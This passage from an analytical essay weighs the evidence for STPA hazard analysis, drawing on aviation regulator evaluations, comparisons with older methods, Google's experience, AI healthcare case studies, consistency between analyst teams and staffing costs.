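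Other aircraft had systems with the same purpose, developed without STPA and approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2016, one of these systems shut down both engines of an aircraft. The only consequence was a delay, and nobody took preventive measures. In 2018, it happened again, and the aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Maintenance staff found no broken part, and investigators traced the shutdown to the software's design. The remedies included new pilot procedures and a software change. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, they matched the recommendations from an STPA analysis of the similar system years earlier.

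The FAA also sponsored an evaluation of STPA by about 20 experts from its own staff, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, ICAO and NASA. The experts took a short course and then applied STPA to real systems that had already passed the standard safety assessment. A separate team collected records of what had gone wrong with these systems in service, and the experts saw the records only after finishing their analyses.

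vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, show part of the reasoning for the engine software. One unsafe control action is that the software orders a shutdown while the aircraft is in flight. It might do this if it wrongly believed that the aircraft was on the ground and an engine was stuck. The signs of a stuck engine are that the actual thrust is high while the pilot's levers command low thrust. The analyst then asks how the software could receive those two signals if nothing had failed. One possible answer is that the pilot has just pulled the levers back and the engines haven't slowed down yet.

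The evaluation identified three catastrophic flaws in systems that were already flying. One involved a combination of two failures, and another involved a single failure that affected several software systems. The third involved no failures, only an interaction between three systems that would shut down both engines if the pilot moved the levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

This is better evidence than most, because the shutdowns happened and the experts didn't know about them. But Rolls-Royce had already shown in 2014 that STPA worked on this kind of system, so we can't infer from the result how well STPA would do on a system picked at random. The people reporting the evaluation also aren't neutral. Thomas wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA.

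The case is also weaker evidence for long lists than it first seems. All three flaws concern one command, the order to shut down an engine. The published table for that command has eight unsafe control actions and leaves out others to save time. A team with a narrow scope could have found the same flaws if it had included that command and worked through its causes in detail.

Screening by likelihood would have been riskier, because a pilot moving the levers unusually fast in particular conditions sounds like a rare event, and a team might have dropped it. Zikrullah's screened version of STPA could similarly drop high-risk scenarios. A team that kept every finding with the highest severity would have kept this one.

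### Comparisons with older methods

Thomas presented the closest thing to an experiment in 2020. Separate teams of professionals analysed the same cooling system using STPA, fault trees or FMEA. None of the teams knew that the real system had later had serious incidents. Only STPA revealed the design flaws behind those incidents, including automation that behaved unsafely in certain situations and wrong assumptions about what the operators would do.

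Thomas and Van Houdt summarise this comparison without saying how many teams took part or how long each one worked. If the STPA teams spent more hours on it, that alone might explain why they found more. The choice of system may also have favoured STPA, because the incidents came from interactions between automation and operators, which STPA is designed to examine. FMEA might have done just as well if the incidents had come from a component failure, such as a worn pump.

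In another comparison, by K. Johnson in 2017, separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. One team used STPA and the other functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method for working out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. Johnson looked at nine types of dangerous coordination between controllers, such as a pilot and an automatic system acting at cross purposes. The functional hazard analysis found nothing in five of the types, which contained about 45% of the known scenarios, and missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four. Overall, it found only about a quarter of the known scenarios.

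The comparison was almost certain to favor STPA, because Johnson measured the functional hazard analysis against scenarios taken from STPA's own results. Johnson had also extended STPA specifically to deal with coordination. A fairer test would start from a list that neither team had written, such as a record of accidents, and would also count anything that the functional hazard analysis found and STPA missed.

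The same problem affects the wider literature. Thomas and Van Houdt list 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. In one, researchers at Beihang University found that fault trees and FMEA had failed to prevent the faults behind 20 serious events, and that STPA identified the gaps. In another, Boeing analysed a system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces automatically during flight tests. Boeing had used the system before, but STPA found new scenarios, and the company changed its software and procedures. None of the 60 entries describes a hazard that an older method found and STPA missed. Most come from talks at STPA workshops, where people are more likely to present a success than a failure.

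### What the regulators thought

After the FAA's evaluation, the experts answered a survey. The percentages that vanHoudt and Thomas report fit a group of 16 people, which makes it possible to work out the votes:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is STPA better at identifying critical assumptions about automation? | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Would it catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice? | 11 | 1 | 4 |
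| Should safety assessments include it? | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Will safety assessments include it? | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The participants' agreement carries some weight because they know the existing process well. More than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. But they had just spent time learning STPA and hadn't tried another new method alongside it, so they were comparing something new with a process that already frustrated them. Some had called the existing requirements heavy and burdensome before they evaluated STPA.

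The question about the 737 MAX also depends on hindsight. Everyone in the room already knew that two of these aircraft had crashed after automation repeatedly pushed the nose down. Seeing that a method could have led to a known cause is much easier than finding that cause among hundreds of scenarios beforehand. Some of the four who gave no answer may have missed part of the discussion, which ran longer than planned.

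Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the participants were the experts who had time to attend, spoke for themselves and not for their agencies, and didn't carry out a complete certification project. The exercise mainly showed that people could produce good findings. A complete project would have shown what it takes to deal with all of them.

### Incidents that never happened

Google runs services such as Maps on software so large that no single engineer understands all of it. Its engineers usually look for hazards by studying past incidents. According to an article published by USENIX, they write a review after an outage and look for changes that would prevent the whole class of incidents. This works well for problems that have already occurred. With STPA, they start from the states that could lead to an outage in the worst conditions, so they can look for hazards before one happens.

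In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) says his team at Google used the method during design to prevent major incidents, and that in one case it saved months of rework. In a talk later that year, Klein (2025) said engineers could use STPA with only a design document. He also said it had found additional issues in past incidents and had spread to other products and parts of the company.

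The flaws were evidently specific enough for engineers to fix, unlike many entries on a long list. But nobody can observe whether fixing them prevented an incident. Suppose a team finds and fixes 20 flaws, each with a 1 in 50 chance of causing an outage during the product's life. That prevents 0.4 outages on average. Fixing a single flaw that was certain to cause an outage would prevent more than twice as many. Counting flaws is therefore a poor way to measure what the work achieved, and so is counting the 30 causes that Rolls-Royce found.

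Google has been adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software, as its engineers discuss in *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, so its experience doesn't quite test the full method either. Hospitals, which have fewer software engineers, probably want a lighter version too.

### AI in medicine and art

For PHASE, their version of STPA for AI, Rismani and colleagues chose three very different systems. The first, an infant-sepsis model, uses linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements to give a risk score. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes. The third is text-to-image software that artists use for storyboards.

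They looked at how people developed each system as well as how people would use it, which helped them find a hazard in the sepsis model. Doctors order certain tests because they already suspect sepsis. If the training data includes the results of those tests, the model may learn to recognise the doctors' suspicion instead of the early signs of the disease. It could look accurate on old records and still be useless as an early warning, because on a ward it would react only after a doctor already suspected sepsis.

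Another finding is that the hospital's policy on alerts determines who is in charge. If physicians may ignore the alerts, they are at the top of the control structure and the alerts are only feedback. If the hospital requires physicians to follow the alerts, the model effectively controls the physicians. Rismani and colleagues drew a diagram for each case, with two control actions in the first and three in the second. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result under both policies, although a false alert is more dangerous when physicians must follow it.

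Flexible roles of this kind are one of PHASE's main changes to STPA. Analysts using PHASE also consider social losses such as privacy, and look for scenarios in which a system's abilities change after its safeguards are in place. Step 3 needed very little change, except that whether an action is unsafe often depends on the social setting as well as its timing.

The lists were fairly short:

| Part of the system's life | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
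|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model: collecting and processing data | 5 | 9 |
| Sepsis model: developing and testing it | 5 | 12 |
| Sepsis model: use by physicians | 3 | 12 |
| Artificial pancreas: delivering insulin | 2 | 17 |

Of the sepsis model's 33 unsafe control actions, 21 occur before any physician uses it. A hospital that analyzed only daily use would miss almost two-thirds of them, including the problem with the tests. For the artificial pancreas, however, including money and quality of life among the losses added little, because the unsafe control actions still amounted to giving too much or too little insulin.

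Rismani and colleagues also compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models. They found STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that come from how a company organises its work. With the artists' software, for example, someone might set a safety filter badly because the person responsible for the requirements had no time to review the data before launch. An engineer examining the filter would see the wrong setting but not the time pressure that led to it.

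Jatho and colleagues also found a problem outside the model when they analysed the score for prescription-drug misuse. Even a perfectly accurate score could lead doctors to protect their own ratings in ways that harm patients.

Few of these findings come from AI systems in ordinary use. The sepsis model ran in "shadow mode", making predictions that clinicians didn't use. This setup can show how often an alert would have been right, but not how a tired physician would respond after repeated false alerts. The insulin algorithm was still a research project, and the text-to-image analysis covered demonstration platforms in general. The coding-agent researchers worked from public documents about a generic company. All these analyses identify things that could go wrong, but they have no operating records to show how often those things happen.

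### Responsibilities without an owner

The coding-agent researchers tried two methods besides STPA to see what each would add. The first was STECA, which Fleming designed for projects that exist only as a written concept. AI companies don't publish such a concept, so *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* assembled one from their safety frameworks, their reports and the laws that apply to them. The researchers then checked whether this concept gave each responsibility an owner, and whether that owner would have the information and authority to carry it out.

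They recorded about 50 points where the concept was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents generally cover technical safeguards in much more detail than who decides what they should allow. Four responsibilities, including incident reporting, had no named owner. The documents named someone who could extend a model's use but nobody with matching power to reduce it.

A company may well have people who do all of this without naming them publicly, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They then checked their requirements against other evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown. Each unknown became a question for the company. An employee could probably answer many of these questions quickly, whereas a typical STPA scenario needs a group of experts to think it through.

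This is useful even to a team that wants a shorter list, since it shows where a list is short only because the diagram is missing an owner. If the hospital had no safety committee and nobody had noticed, its table would have no rows for setting the threshold or suspending the model.

The second method, FRAM, drew attention to how safeguards gradually loosen as exceptions accumulate. This drift is hard to fit into a table of unsafe control actions because no single exception has to be one.

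The researchers conclude that the three methods complement each other and also complement tests of the model. The second claim is easy to accept, since no test of the model would reveal a responsibility without an owner. The first is less certain, because people who look at a system a second and third time usually notice something new, whatever method they use. To separate the effect of the methods from the effect of looking again, someone would have to give one team all three methods and another team the same number of hours with STPA alone.

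### Would another team find the same things?

If two competent teams produce very different lists, neither can treat its own as complete. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats such differences as normal for these methods, which record the analysts' judgements so that others can challenge them. The record helps a reviewer who disagrees with a listed hazard, but it doesn't help with hazards that nobody wrote down.

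PHASE has the same problem. Its lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors and some outside experts then commented on them. Rismani and colleagues warn that an analyst who is free to include social factors is also free to leave them out. They suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then comparing their lists.

Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says one benefit of his procedure for step 4 is that the results depend less on who does the analysis. The Rolls-Royce engine system, which other researchers later gave to people with standard STPA training, offers some support for consistency. Thomas and Van Houdt say these people consistently found the flaws, including the catastrophic one, but they don't give a rate of agreement or the number of people. Agreement on the worst flaw is what matters to a team that plans to keep only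 the most serious findings, but a team that wants to claim it has covered everything also needs to know whether analysts agree on the rest of the list.

Measuring this wouldn't be difficult. Suppose two teams analyse the hospital separately. The first finds 120 scenarios, the second finds 100, and 60 are on both lists, so together they have 160. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if the two searches were independent, it probably found about half of all the scenarios. That suggests a total of about 200, of which both teams missed about 40.

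The true number would probably be higher, because the searches wouldn't be fully independent. Teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and teams that use the same language model may also share its mistakes. Someone would also have to decide which scenarios count as the same, which is as hard here as it is when merging. Still, the hospital would learn more from even a rough estimate than from the length of either list. If the two teams agreed on nearly all the severe scenarios and differed only on minor ones, the hospital could shorten its list with much more confidence.

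### Staff time

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA takes much less time and money than the traditional methods. The American defence company L3Harris reported in 2020 that STPA found relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. Even if these claims are true, STPA may leave a team with more work. Suppose an older method finds 10 hazards in 60 hours and STPA finds 60 in the same time. STPA takes one hour per hazard instead of six, but the team has 50 more hazards to deal with.

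Learning the method also takes time. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, held a one-week seminar and a one-week workshop to understand STPA, followed by a case study in 2023. Sending ten people to both the seminar and the workshop would take 100 person-days before any reactor analysis began. Thomas and Van Houdt say a project should also have an expert facilitator, a role that typically requires years of experience on large projects. One of the regulators' experts listed the staffing needed for a good STPA among the main things they had learned.

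Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe an audit of a government-funded STPA of a highly consequential information system. The team was very talented, but its work wasn't meeting the sponsor's expectations. For a hospital with no experience of STPA, an hour of an expert's time early on may be more useful than another 50 scenarios.

The published AI analyses only partly report how much work they took. For the artificial pancreas analysis by Rismani and colleagues, the lead author met regularly with two specialists. The paper says in one place that they met monthly for eight months, and in another that they met every two weeks from February to August 2023. If each meeting lasted an hour, the meetings took about 24 to 45 hours of the three people's combined time, not counting work between meetings. The text-to-image analysis took eight interviews and a workshop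 with 15 participants.

To keep the first round small, their guideline recommends no more than ten losses, two to six hazards, and four or five control actions. They say that two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action are usually easy to find. Five control actions, each unsafe in four ways, would therefore give 40 to 100 scenarios. The longest such list would be less than half as long as the coding agent's.

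A team has to weigh these costs against the cost of finding a flaw late. Rolls-Royce changed its design after two years of flight tests, when engineers had to revise and recheck work they had already finished. Finding the same flaws on paper would have been cheaper. This supports analysing early more than it supports writing down every scenario, since a short analysis in the first month may save more than a complete one in the third year.

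Finally, a long list can put the company that owns it at a disadvantage. The regulators' experts told Thomas and Van Houdt that manufacturers have little reason to share what a stronger method finds if the regulator hasn't adopted that method. New concerns can lengthen certification, while a competitor that never looked for them faces no extra questions. A supplier of medical AI could be in the same position, and a hospital that buys its model may never see the findings most useful to the hospital's team.
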